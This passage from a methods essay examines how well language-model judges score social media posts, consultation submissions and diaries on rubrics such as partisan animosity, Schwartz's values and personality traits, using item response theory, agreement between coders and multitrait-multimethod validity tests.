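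No such test can connect the rubric to the original survey, because the two share no items, answer scale or respondents. We can only check whether attitudes with the same names group together in the same way in both.

### How the eight attitudes move in the survey experiment

The best published survey evidence comes from correlating treatment effects. Voelkel and colleagues estimated the effect of each of 25 treatments on each of eight outcomes. For every pair of outcomes, they then correlated the effects across the 25 treatments. A high correlation means that treatments that lower one outcome tend to lower the other. They take this as a sign that the two outcomes are causally linked or overlap in meaning. Correlation across treatments is a third level of analysis, separate from correlation across people and across posts.

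| | Animosity | Distrust | Distance | Biased facts | Opposition to bipartisanship | Candidates | Practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | 0.73 | | | | | | |
| Distance | 0.71 | 0.58 | | | | | |
| Biased facts | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | | | | |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.53 | | | |
| Candidates | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | | |
| Practices | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.75 | |
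| Violence | −0.02 | −0.24 | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.27 |

Animosity varies with distrust, distance, biased evaluation of facts, opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic candidates. It is only weakly related to support for undemocratic practices and unrelated to support for violence. Voelkel and colleagues conclude that animosity is not a single construct underlying all of these.

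Some treatments improved one outcome while worsening another. In one, participants were told that the news media profit from polarization and that most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of it. This lowered animosity by 10.2 points, the second-largest effect in the experiment, but raised support for undemocratic practices. Another treatment showed scenes of unrest and repression in countries where democracy had collapsed, followed by footage of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It lowered support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for violence by 2.3 points. These opposing changes would partly cancel in a total of the eight outcomes.

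The observed correlation between effects on animosity and effects on violence was −0.02, lower than specialists had expected. Before seeing the results, 98 academics and 51 practitioners who work on polarization forecast the effects. The academics' forecasts implied a correlation of 0.46, and the practitioners' implied 0.51.

The evidence of separation is stronger for violence than for practices. Each correlation rests on only 25 treatments. Treating them as a random sample gives a 95 per cent interval around −0.02 of about −0.41 to 0.38, which excludes both forecasts. The interval around the 0.25 between animosity and practices is about −0.16 to 0.59, which includes the forecasts for this pair, 0.46 and 0.50. The stronger evidence that these two separate is that some treatments moved them in opposite directions. Sampling error also weakens every correlation with violence, because the effects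 on violence were small, from −2.8 to 2.3 points, so a larger share of their variation is noise.

Voelkel and colleagues found similar correlations among Democrats and Republicans, and among weak and strong partisans. But the outcomes group differently when people are compared with each other. More conservative participants scored higher on six of the eight outcomes but lower on social distance and support for violence. Social distance therefore moves with animosity when a treatment changes people's minds, even though the two have opposite relations to ideology. So even within one survey, which attitudes belong together depends on whether one looks at treatment effects or at differences between people.

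### How they cluster in posts

Piccardi and colleagues examined the marks on all the posts that X recommended to their participants. They used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sums capturing most of the variation in the marks, without assuming that anything causes it. The eight lines fell into three clusters:

- undemocratic practices, partisan violence and undemocratic candidates
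- opposition to bipartisanship, alone
- partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts

The last cluster matches the experiment well. Its four members have an average correlation of 0.59 across treatments. Practices and candidates are also close in both, and their correlation of 0.75 is the highest in the experiment.

The subscales group differently in posts than they did in the experiment. Support for violence correlated at only 0.27 with support for undemocratic practices and −0.04 with support for undemocratic candidates in the experiment, but in posts it clusters with both. Opposition to bipartisanship had an average correlation of 0.56 across treatments with the four members of the animosity cluster, almost as high as theirs with one another, but in posts it is separate from them. Support for undemocratic candidates also correlated with animosity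 at 0.56 in the experiment, but in posts the two fall in different clusters.

The last of these changes has a plausible explanation. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that animosity matters for voting because abandoning an undemocratic candidate of one's own party helps the other party. A survey respondent who answers the question about candidates has to weigh that consequence. Someone writing a post can praise or condemn a candidate without choosing between two parties, so the link between the two attitudes may be absent.

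Other differences may come from the rubric. The prompts for undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates give the same five examples, including encouraging political violence, so a single sentence urging violence can be scored yes on three subscales. Opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust had identical rules in Jia and colleagues' rubric. When Piccardi and colleagues gave each its own definition, the two fell into different clusters.

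How often each mark occurs also affects the correlations. If a judge says yes to one line on 5 per cent of posts and to another on 50 per cent, the two cannot correlate above 0.23, even if every post with the rare mark also has the common one. Two lines that each get a yes on 5 per cent of posts can reach 1. Marks that occur about equally often therefore tend to cluster together. The three most frequent marks in the X posts, social distance, biased evaluation and animosity, are all in the same cluster. Analysts often avoid this problem with tetrachoric correlations, which assume that each yes or no depends on whether a continuous tendency crosses a threshold, and estimate the correlation between those tendencies.

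Some of the structure could also come from the judge. Experts expected animosity and support for violence to go together, and a model trained on what such people write may have learned the same association. It might then score a post as supporting violence when the post expresses only contempt. Researchers who study human raters call this a halo effect. A developer could test for it by having a different coder score each line, without seeing the other seven, and comparing the correlations among the coders' scores with those among the judge's scores. Rescoring the same posts without the shared examples would show how much of the first cluster comes from the prompts.

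### What four out of eight means

Of the 256 possible patterns of marks, 163 meet Piccardi and colleagues' threshold of four yeses, and 70 have exactly four. The clusters determine which of these patterns are common.

Take the extreme case in which the lines of a cluster always appear together. Let A be 1 if a post shows the animosity cluster, B be 1 if it shows the cluster of practices, violence and candidates, and C be 1 if it opposes bipartisanship. Each is 0 otherwise. The total is then

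4A + 3B + C

A post can reach four on the animosity cluster alone. A post that supports an undemocratic practice, violence and an undemocratic candidate reaches only three, and keeps its position unless it also opposes bipartisanship. Animosity is enough on its own and support for violence is not because the survey happened to have more items on animosity, not because anyone decided that it should count for more.

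Actual posts are less regular, but the animosity cluster still carries half the weight in the total. Voelkel and colleagues use "antidemocratic attitudes" more narrowly, to mean support for violence and undemocratic actions. They explicitly exclude biased evaluation of facts and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post can therefore pass the threshold without expressing any antidemocratic attitude in their sense.

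The size of the total matters too. In the version of the feed with less of this content, the software pushed a flagged post down by its position times its score times ten, so a post with eight yeses moved twice as far as one with four from the same position. This treats the number of attitudes as an amount of one thing, but the four extra yeses might be more signs of the same hostility or a second, unrelated problem.

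A threshold of four protects against stray errors. Suppose the judge gives a false yes on each line for 10 per cent of harmless posts, and its errors on different lines are independent. Then 57 per cent of harmless posts get at least one yes, but only 0.5 per cent get four or more. The protection disappears if the errors have a common cause, such as heated language, because the false yeses then fall on the same posts.

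The total could also be treated as an index, like Borsboom's example of socio-economic status. The clusters would then not be a problem, since the components of an index need not correlate. But the weights need a reason, and the fact that a survey measured eight outcomes is a weak reason to count each one equally. Voelkel and colleagues had a reason to average the thermometer with the money that participants gave to an opponent, because treatment effects on the two correlated at 0.83. No comparable evidence supports combining animosity and support for violence in one score.

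### Item response models

Psychometricians have an alternative to counting, called item response theory. It treats each mark as evidence about an unobserved quantity θ, here the amount of some attribute in a text. In a common version, the probability that a text with a given θ gets a yes on a line is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the value of θ at which yes and no are equally likely. The discrimination a controls how steeply the probability of a yes rises around that point. For a line with b = 1 and a = 2, texts at θ = 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. If a is only 0.5, the same texts have probabilities of 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62, so a yes gives much less information about θ.

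To score a text, one finds the θ that best explains its whole pattern of marks. This sounds as if a yes on a rarely satisfied line should count for more, but under this formula it doesn't. If the lines are independent once θ is known, the probability of a pattern is the product of the probabilities for its marks. In the logarithm of that product, the only term that contains both θ and the marks is

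θ × (a₁G₁ + a₂G₂ + … + aₖGₖ)

where G is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two texts with the same weighted sum of yeses therefore get the same θ, however difficult the lines were. When all the discriminations are equal, ordering texts by θ is the same as ordering them by a plain count. The count is a sound way to order texts if this model is true, which requires a single θ.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to training, with a method called Rubric Response Theory. A small network predicts each rubric line's difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the line, and the reward for an answer is its estimated θ. The method replaces the curve above with one based on the normal distribution, under which difficulty can change how texts are ranked.

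The change is smaller than it sounds. Suppose three lines have equal discriminations of 1, and θ is assumed to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before scoring. One text passes two lines of difficulty 0 and fails a third of difficulty 3, while another passes only the difficult line. Their estimates are 0.75 and 0.51, so the text that passes two lines still ranks higher. The order reverses only when the third line's difficulty rises to about 4, where the estimates are 0.76 and 0.78. An average text would pass such a line about 3 times in 100,000. In a comparison with equal discriminations, Yazdani and colleagues found no reversals between answers that passed different numbers of lines. The method only broke ties, separating 83.3 per cent of tied pairs on medical questions and 39.3 per cent on science questions.

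So switching to an item response model would not, by itself, rank a calm call for violence below a post with several milder marks. A platform that considers support for violence worse has to give that line more weight based on the harm it expects, because it can't derive that judgement from correlations between marks.

Yazdani and colleagues used their method to train a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on four sets of questions with rubrics. Its answers satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the rubric lines than those of a model trained on the usual weighted sum. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and 0.1 points, and each condition had only one training run, so the gain in quality is modest and uncertain. The method looks more useful for reducing the judge's marking. When it chose the most informative half of the lines for the judge to mark, the resulting model stayed within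 0.1 points of one trained the ordinary way with every line marked.

All of this assumes that a higher θ makes a yes more likely on every line, that the lines share one target, and that nothing else links their marks. Yazdani and colleagues tested the last assumption and found that the estimated θ accounted for 73 to 85 per cent of the statistical dependence between pairs of marks. Most of the rest was between lines with similar wording, where the share of redundant pairs exceeded the chance rate by 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points. For the lines least alike in wording, the excess was at most 0.7 points. Such a model would double-count pairs like the prompts for undemocratic practices and candidates, which have identical examples.

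They also tested how well the other marks on an answer predict a missing one. For a given line of a rubric, the predictions ranked an answer that passed above one that failed 65.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A simple average of the other marks did as well as the full model. So the lines of these rubrics are related, but fairly weakly, even though every line in a rubric is supposed to describe a good answer to the same question.

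The eight-attitude rubric is a worse candidate, because its three clusters violate the assumption of a single target. A developer could fit a model with a separate θ for each cluster, which would give each post three scores. Yazdani and colleagues mention using several targets as an option for rubrics with explicit trade-offs. Someone would still have to decide how much animosity is as bad as a given amount of support for violence, but that decision would at least be visible.

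The method also raises a question of invariance, because the network updates its difficulties and discriminations during training. Unless some lines keep fixed values to anchor the scale, a θ of 1 late in training may not indicate the same quality as a θ of 1 at the start. This is harmless when the procedure only compares answers to the same question at the same step.

### Schwartz's circle of values

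The eight attitudes come from a survey, where they were chosen for their importance to democracy without a theory of how they fit together. By contrast, the current version of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges 19 values in a circle that shows how they relate. Neighbours, such as caring and concern for everyone's welfare, share a motivation, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, conflict. The circle is also divided into four larger groups. Self-transcendence, which covers concern for others and for nature, lies opposite self-enhancement, and openness to change lies opposite conservation, which covers security, tradition and conformity.

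In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a feed on this theory because it describes trade-offs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text, scores each post from 0 to 6 on all 19 values. Users give each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software ranks posts by the weighted sum of their scores. A post that scores 6 on caring and 0 on everything else has a total of 6 for a user who weights caring at 1, and −6 for a user who weights it at −1.

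A score of 0 means either that the value is absent from the post or that the post contradicts it. A post that ridicules religious tradition gets a 0 on tradition, and so does a weather report. A user who sets the weight on tradition to 1 would presumably want the weather report ranked higher, but the two posts tie. The opposition between values enters through the users' weights because the scores cannot record it.

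This makes the circle hard to find in the scores even if it is there. Suppose one post in ten expresses caring, one in ten expresses achievement, and none expresses both. Two values can't be more opposed than that on a scale without negative numbers, yet with yes-or-no marks the correlation is only −0.11. And for any given value, most of the 212,663 posts the researchers scored got a 0, although 94.4 per cent of posts expressed at least one value.

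The study measured people's values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, whose 57 questions yield a score for each value relative to the person's other values. Calling everything important therefore doesn't raise a person's scores, and anyone who scores high on one value must score lower on others. A post, by contrast, can score high on several values at once. "So proud of my sister, top of her class and off to nurse in a refugee camp" expresses both achievement and caring. If the judge gives it 5 on each, the scores cancel out for a user who sets caring to 1 and achievement to −1, and the post ties with one that expresses no values.

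Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the judge, GPT-4o, with people on 4,562 posts that at least four annotators had labelled. GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points on average, while a single annotator's scores differed from the average of the other annotators by 1.07. The judge did at least as well as a single annotator on all values except stimulation, hedonism and achievement. That is respectable, but because so many scores are zero, it would be useful to compare the judge's error with that of a judge that always answered 0. Accuracy on each value is also weak evidence that the correlations between values are right, because small errors in the same direction on several values can change the correlations while keeping every average error low.

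Readers provided a more direct test. In the first experiment, 141 people saw pairs of feeds made from their own X posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They picked the feed with more of that value in 76.1 per cent of 564 trials, against 50 per cent expected from guessing. The rate ranged from 47.1 per cent for interpersonal conformity (avoiding upsetting others) to 100 per cent for dominance, which had only four trials. The paper's text gives the 100 per cent to preservation of nature instead, but its table puts that value at 90.

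This shows that the scores reflect something people recognize as the named value for most of the 19 values, but not that people can tell neighbouring values apart, because the alternative was always X's own ranking. People might recognize a feed ranked by concern for everyone's welfare as "caring" just as often. Asking readers to choose between feeds ranked by two different values would test the circle, since neighbours should be easier to confuse than opposites.

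People found feeds harder to recognise when they combined several values. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and then tried to pick out the feed that used them. Those who changed one slider were right 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who changed two or more. Within the second group, the number of sliders changed made no clear difference. People evidently find a weighted sum of values hard to recognise in a feed, even when they chose the weights.

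Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether users' slider settings follow the circle of values, with similar weights for neighbouring values and opposing weights for opposite ones. They report an average correlation of −0.15, which they interpret as support. However, their printed formula assigns neighbouring values a number near 1 and opposite values −1, so a positive correlation would support the theory. Either the formula or the sign is probably a misprint. The correlation is weak in any case, and it concerns what people want to see rather than what posts express.

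They also measured how strongly each value appeared in the feeds of the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, giving more weight to posts near the top. Self-transcendence was 4.47 points higher in the new feeds than under X's ranking, and its opposite, self-enhancement, was 1.27 points higher. Openness to change rose by 3.83 points and its opposite, conservation, by 1.31. Opposite sides of the circle rose together because the ranking favoured posts that expressed values of any kind. These are averages over people with different aims, so they aren't a proper test of the theory, but they do suggest that the scores share a general component, something like how much a post expresses values at all, which the questionnaire's relative scoring would remove.

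The scored posts would allow a proper test of whether the circle holds for posts. The nineteen values make 171 pairs, and if the circle holds, two values should correlate less the farther apart they are on it. One would first subtract each post's average score from its scores to remove the general component, and then allow for the negative correlations that this subtraction creates.

The judge would also have to score the values one at a time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues put all 19 in a single prompt because Schwartz regards them as related, and GPT-4o's training data very likely includes his theory. The prompt's two worked examples both give positive scores to caring, equality and tolerance, which are next to each other on the circle, and zeros to every value on the opposite side. A circular pattern in the scores could therefore come from the prompt or the training data rather than from the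 posts.

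## Whether the scores agree with human coders and with authors' own survey answers

Correlations between rubric lines are only worth studying if the scores on each line are right. That could mean that the judge gives a text the same score every time, that its score matches a trained coder's, or that its score fits the author's questionnaire answers. A judge can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Qwen model, for example, scored consultation submissions very consistently, but its scores were almost unrelated to the authors' survey answers.

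### Repeating the same score

For *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025), Marengo, Montag and Settanni had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 1,214 Italian Facebook users on the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each model rated the same year of a user's posts ten separate times. The intraclass correlation for a single rating ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.89 for GPT-4o, depending on the trait and the year.

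Averaging several runs removes most of this noise. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For GPT-4o's lowest figure, 0.641, ten ratings give 6.41/6.77, or 0.947, which is what Marengo and colleagues found.

Repeated runs score the same text, so they measure only the judge's inconsistency. When Marengo and colleagues compared scores from two consecutive years of posts, the correlations for the same users were only 0.37 to 0.58, even after averaging ten runs. Personality changes slowly, so much of the difference between years probably comes from what people happened to post about. This is a problem when a score is treated as a fact about the author, but not when a feed ranks single posts.

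### Matching the coders

The usual statistic for agreement between coders is Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The chance figure is how often two ratings would differ if drawn at random from both coders' pooled ratings. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much disagreement as random pairing would produce, and a negative value means more disagreement than that. With ordered ratings, a 1 against a 3 counts as a larger disagreement than a 1 against a 2.

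The two researchers who coded the Facebook posts for Jia and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.895 on the total of the eight attitudes. The team then compared GPT-4 with the coders' ratings on the 200 posts held out for testing. The alpha for the total was 0.78, and Spearman's rho, which correlates the two rank orders, was 0.75. GPT-4's results on the separate rubric lines varied much more:

| Rubric line | Alpha between the two coders | Alpha between GPT-4 and coders | GPT-4's accuracy |
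|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 0.889 | 0.806 | 90.5% |
| Undemocratic practices | 0.798 | −0.093 | 72.5% |
| Partisan violence | 0.697 | 0.730 | 90.0% |
| Undemocratic candidates | 0.798 | 0.321 | 97.5% |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | 0.810 | 0.689 | 89.0% |
| Social distrust | 0.775 | 0.608 | 79.0% |
| Social distance | 0.807 | 0.685 | 77.5% |
| Biased evaluation of facts | 0.756 | 0.507 | 56.0% |

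Accuracy here is the share of posts on which GPT-4's rating exactly matched the coders' rating. GPT-4 agreed with the coders about as well as they agreed with each other on partisan violence, but it did noticeably worse on most other items.

GPT-4's total differed from the coders' total by 1.2 points on average, on a scale from 8 to 24. Most posts score near the bottom of that scale. The coders gave the minimum rating of 1 in 79.2 per cent of cases, so the average post had about 1.7 ratings above the minimum, each adding one or two points. A judge that gave every post an 8 without reading it would therefore have been off by between 1.7 and 3.3 points on average. GPT-4 clearly did better than that, but its advantage is smaller than the 1.2-point error would imply if scores were spread across the whole scale.

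### When almost every post gets the same rating

GPT-4's accuracy was highest on undemocratic candidates, where its alpha was the second lowest. The coders scored 99 per cent of the posts as 1 on both that line and undemocratic practices, so a judge that always answered 1 would be more accurate than GPT-4 on both. Across all eight lines, that judge's accuracy would average 79.2 per cent, compared with 81.5 per cent for GPT-4.

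Undemocratic practices shows what alpha adds. Of the 200 posts, 99 per cent is 198, which leaves two with a higher rating. GPT-4 disagreed with the coders on 27.5 per cent, or 55 posts. Suppose that it gave a 2 to both of the posts that the coders had rated 2, and also to 55 of the other 198. The pool of 400 ratings then contains 59 twos and 341 ones, so

observed disagreement = 55/200 = 0.275

expected disagreement = 2 × 59 × 341 / (400 × 399) = 0.252

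α = 1 − 0.275/0.252 = −0.09

This is almost exactly the published figure, so the real breakdown was probably similar. If so, GPT-4 flagged both posts that the coders had flagged, but it flagged 57 in total, so only 3.5 per cent of its flags were correct. The likely cause is the printed rule, which gives a 2 to any post with name-calling or emotion. The judge that always answers 1 gets an alpha of about 0, which is appropriate because its answers don't depend on the posts.

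Jia and colleagues say that errors on the two rare lines hardly affect the ranking, because the coders' ratings on those lines almost never vary. That is reasonable for ordering an ordinary feed. But a platform would presumably care most about catching the rare post that supports rejecting an election result, and two examples are too few to estimate reliably how often the judge would catch one. Even if GPT-4 got both right, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate would run from 16 to 100 per cent. A random sample would need about 5,000 posts to contain 50 examples at this frequency, so a developer would do better to search for them deliberately.

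### What a shared codebook hides

The coders and GPT-4 worked from the same scheme, so their agreement shows only that GPT-4 can apply it roughly as its authors do. A mistake in the scheme would bias both sets of scores in the same direction, so agreement can't show that the scheme describes the attitudes correctly.

GPT-4 agreed best with the coders on partisan animosity, where the scheme covers only name-calling and emotion, which are both fairly easy to spot. A coder and a judge who follow the scheme will both give the candidate's tearful thank-you to volunteers a 2 for partisan animosity, even though the post contains none. Comparing GPT-4 with coders who had seen only the definition, "dislike for opposing partisans", and not the list of factors would be a harder test, because those coders could disagree with the scheme.

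Agreement on the total has a similar weakness. Emotion counts toward the score on all eight lines, so a coder and a judge who both notice when a post is emotional will produce similar totals even if they agree on little else.

### The consultation on AI regulation

Jia and colleagues had no survey answers from the people whose posts they studied, so they couldn't compare the scores with self-report. *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, by Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, makes that comparison using the European Commission's public consultation on AI regulation, which drew 857 submissions in 2020 and 2021. For 348 of these, the same organisation or person had also answered survey questions about safety, rights and explainability (whether people can find out how an AI system reached a decision). Their judge, the Qwen model, scored each submission from 0 to 5 on the same three concerns.

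| Concern | Agreement between five runs (intraclass correlation) | Correlation with survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.995 | 0.029 |
| Rights | 0.996 | 0.176 |
| Explainability | 0.994 | 0.097 |

Only the correlation for rights is statistically significant, and even there the text scores account for about 3 per cent of the variance in the survey answers. The average text score and the average survey answer differ by about two points on each concern.

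Random noise doesn't explain this. Noise multiplies a true correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Variation between the judge's runs could lower a true correlation of 0.50 only to about 0.499. Noise in the survey could lower it to 0.176 only if the survey answers had a reliability of about 0.12, which would make them nearly useless.

The scores and survey answers differ partly because they came from different questions. The judge was asked whether the text "talk[s] about safety risks", while survey respondents were asked how concerned they were. An organisation that is very worried about safety but writes only about trade secrets gets a 0 from the judge. Another may not be especially worried but discuss safety at length because the Commission's consultation paper did.

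Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then rewrote the prompt to ask for a prediction of the survey answers, and added examples and a description of each point on the scale. The correlations stayed between 0.046 and 0.163. They conclude that the problem isn't only the prompt's wording. This is probably right, but the new prompt was only a partial test, because the judge still had to give a 5 when the issue was the submission's central theme and a 0 when the text didn't mention it. This means the judge was mostly scoring how prominent the issue was.

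The gap between text and survey also depended on who was writing. After putting both measures on a common scale, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina subtracted each respondent's survey score from the text score. Random errors alone would average roughly zero in every group. Business associations expressed more concern in their submissions than in the survey, with a difference of 1.00. Public authorities and trade unions expressed less, with differences of −0.70 and −0.79, although there were only eight trade unions. The difference was 0.24 for companies and slightly below zero for academics, campaign groups and individual citizens.

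Batzdorfer and Santagiustina think the survey and the text score may both capture real but different expressions of a concern, so they don't treat the survey as the truth and the text score as a failure. A business association writing to a regulator has to consider its members, competitors and reputation, which may lead it to stress risks that it would rate lower in a questionnaire. They add that their data can't show why any group behaved as it did.

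This reading is sensible, and under it the scores would still be valid as a measure of publicly expressed concern. But that claim needs its own evidence, such as ratings from people who have read the submissions. The study also found that respondents who reported strong concern about safety in the survey gave more support to explainability, whether or not their text scores matched their answers. Both variables come from the survey, so this result is evidence about the survey and can't validate the judge's scores.

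### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 measuring several traits by several methods and examining all the correlations together. If researchers measure only one trait, a correlation of 0.4 between two measures could reflect that trait or anything else the measures share. Including other traits shows whether the correlation is specific to the named trait.

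The consultation study measured three concerns by two methods. These are the correlations between methods, with the matching concerns in bold:

| | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: safety | **0.03** | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Judge: rights | 0.13 | **0.18** | 0.16 |
| Judge: explainability | 0.07 | 0.07 | **0.10** |

Campbell and Fiske's first test, convergent validity, requires the bold figures to be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. None of these is large. Part of discriminant validity is that each bold figure should be higher than every other figure in its row and column. Rights passes narrowly, because the judge's rights score correlates almost as well with the survey answer on explainability. Safety fails because the survey answer on safety correlates more strongly with the judge's rights score (0.13) than with its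 safety score (0.03). Explainability fails in the same way. With 348 respondents, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, so most of these differences could be chance. Even so, the results don't support using the scores as three separate measures.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suspect that the judge's scores mostly reflect one broad quality, such as how much concern a text expresses, whatever the topic. Their prompt may have contributed to this by asking for all three scores in one reply.

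A complete matrix has two more blocks, one for correlations among the judge's own three scores and one for correlations among the three survey answers. Campbell and Fiske want the bold figures to exceed these as well. If the judge's safety and rights scores correlated at 0.6, while its safety score correlated at 0.03 with the survey's safety answer, the scores would reflect the method far more than the concern. Finally, the pattern of correlations among traits should be similar under every method.

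The methods also have to be different enough. Marengo and colleagues found that Gemini's and GPT-4o's ratings of the same year of posts correlated at 0.53 to 0.78, far above either model's agreement with the users' own answers. Two language models trained on much the same text can share a mistake, so agreement between them is weak evidence of validity. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares how language models describe themselves with how they behave. It uses human ratings of behaviour as its main standard, because a language model acting as judge may share biases with the models it rates.

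### Choosing text scores by how well they fit the scale

In other studies, text scores do track self-report. *Augmenting Rating-Scale Measures with Text-Derived Items Using the Information-Determined Scoring (IDS) Framework* (Watson, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 693 secondary school students in China who answered 20 questions about depression, wrote an essay and completed 12 unfinished sentences. The researchers dropped one question that overlapped with another and fitted an item response model to the remaining 19.

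A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, then scored each of the 13 texts for depression under four simple prompts, including one to compare the student with a typical peer and one to judge how concerned a clinician should be. This gave 52 candidate items. Watson and colleagues added the candidates to the 19 questions one at a time, holding the questions' difficulties and discriminations fixed so that the candidate couldn't change what the scale measured. They kept the most informative prompt for each text.

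"Informative" has an exact meaning here. For a yes-or-no item in the model introduced earlier, the information about θ is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

When yes and no are equally likely, an item with a discrimination of 2 gives 2² × 0.25 = 1 unit of information, while an item with a discrimination of 0.5 gives about 0.06. The standard error of a person's estimated θ is roughly one over the square root of the total information. A text score unrelated to the depression questions has a discrimination near zero and adds almost no information, however well it matches a human reader's opinion, so Watson and colleagues did not need human coders.

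For the 231 students held out for testing, the 13 text items together provided as much information as up to 6.3 average questions, so a typical text provided about half as much information as one more question. In a simulated test that picked the most useful question each time, 46.3 per cent of students reached a standard error of 0.3 or less after ten questions with the texts, compared with 35.5 per cent without them.

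The gain in precision is weaker evidence than it looks. In this kind of model, adding any item with a discrimination above zero raises the information, so the standard error was almost bound to fall. Students' ratings of their suicidal intentions, collected in a separate question, provide better evidence. Over the first ten questions, the combined estimates explained 4 percentage points more of the variance in those ratings than the questions did alone, a modest but real sign that the texts contain something relevant to depression. Because the study measured only one trait, it can't show whether the text items measure depression or general unhappiness.

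Watson and colleagues also ran the procedure on 3,000 invented students, whose texts provided as much information as 16 questions. A language model had written those texts from profiles that included each student's level of depression, which probably made them easier for another model to score than real teenagers' writing.

This procedure is nearly the reverse of converting a scale into a rubric. The questionnaire remains the standard, and developers keep a prompt only if its scores fit the same people's questionnaire answers. To do this for partisan animosity, a developer would need authors who had filled in the feeling thermometer and were willing to share their posts.

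### Diaries, interviews and posts

The strongest evidence that a prompt can recover several traits at once comes from psychiatry. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had 108 adults record a one-minute diary about the day's most significant event, on about 15 days each. Six language models, answering as if they were the participant, scored the transcripts for five kinds of psychological problem, and the researchers averaged the scores across models. Participants also rated themselves every evening on an 81-item questionnaire.

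The average correlation between text scores and self-ratings was 0.42 for differences between people and 0.28 for differences between one person's better and worse days. In every domain, the text score correlated more strongly with the self-rating for that domain than with any of the other four, so these scores pass the test that the consultation scores failed. The 0.42 average is also close to the agreement that earlier research found between people's reports of their own problems and reports by others who know them.

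The text scores agreed less well with a questionnaire that participants had filled in at the start of the study. The average correlation fell to 0.28, and some scores correlated most strongly with the wrong domain. The participants' own daily ratings showed the same problems, so Ringwald and colleagues reasonably attribute them to the difference between daily and one-off questions rather than to the models.

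Antagonism is the closest of the five domains to partisan animosity. The text scores for antagonism were lower than the self-ratings and didn't correlate reliably with interviewers' ratings. People apparently leave their nastier behaviour out of a diary but admit to it on a questionnaire. On social media, text scores may instead be higher than self-ratings, since insulting the other party can win approval.

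Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, report similar success with the Big Five. Seven models scored video diaries and recordings of people saying whatever came to mind, and the scores matched self-reports about as well as other people's judgements usually do. That benchmark comes from earlier research, as the study did not compare the models with ratings from friends or family (University of Michigan, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*). The two projects share a group of diary-keepers, so they are not fully independent.

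Longer texts don't guarantee closer agreement with self-reports. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini score 518 interview transcripts averaging almost 3,000 words. Its scores correlated with self-reported traits at between −0.09 and 0.16. They then trained another model, GPT-4.1 mini, on four-fifths of the interviews and their questionnaire scores, and tested it on the rest. The correlation reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but stayed slightly negative for openness. For extraversion, it was 0.39 in one training run and 0.17 in another with identical settings.

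The high correlations may partly reflect the mix of groups in the sample. It included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, trauma patients, students and others, and the interviewers asked each group about its own circumstances. If the groups differ in average conscientiousness, a trained model could do well by identifying someone as a firefighter and predicting the average firefighter's score. Correlations within each group would show how much of the 0.72 depends on differences between groups.

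| Study | Texts | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Batzdorfer and Santagiustina | Public consultation submissions | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Zhu and colleagues, prompt only | Interviews | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Marengo and colleagues | Two years of Facebook posts | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Ringwald and colleagues | About 15 short diaries per person | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| Zhu and colleagues, after training | Interviews | −0.14 to 0.72 |

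These studies differ in their traits, models and questionnaires, so the table isn't a clean comparison. One plausible pattern is that prompts do best when people have been asked to talk about how they felt and behaved, and several recordings are averaged. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) directly supports the first part. Writing prompts designed to bring out a particular trait produced better agreement with self-report than generic ones, because people wrote more that was relevant to the trait. In the same study, models trained to predict people's evaluations of the texts themselves reached an average correlation of 0.83, so how a text comes across is evidently easier to score than what its author would say on a questionnaire.

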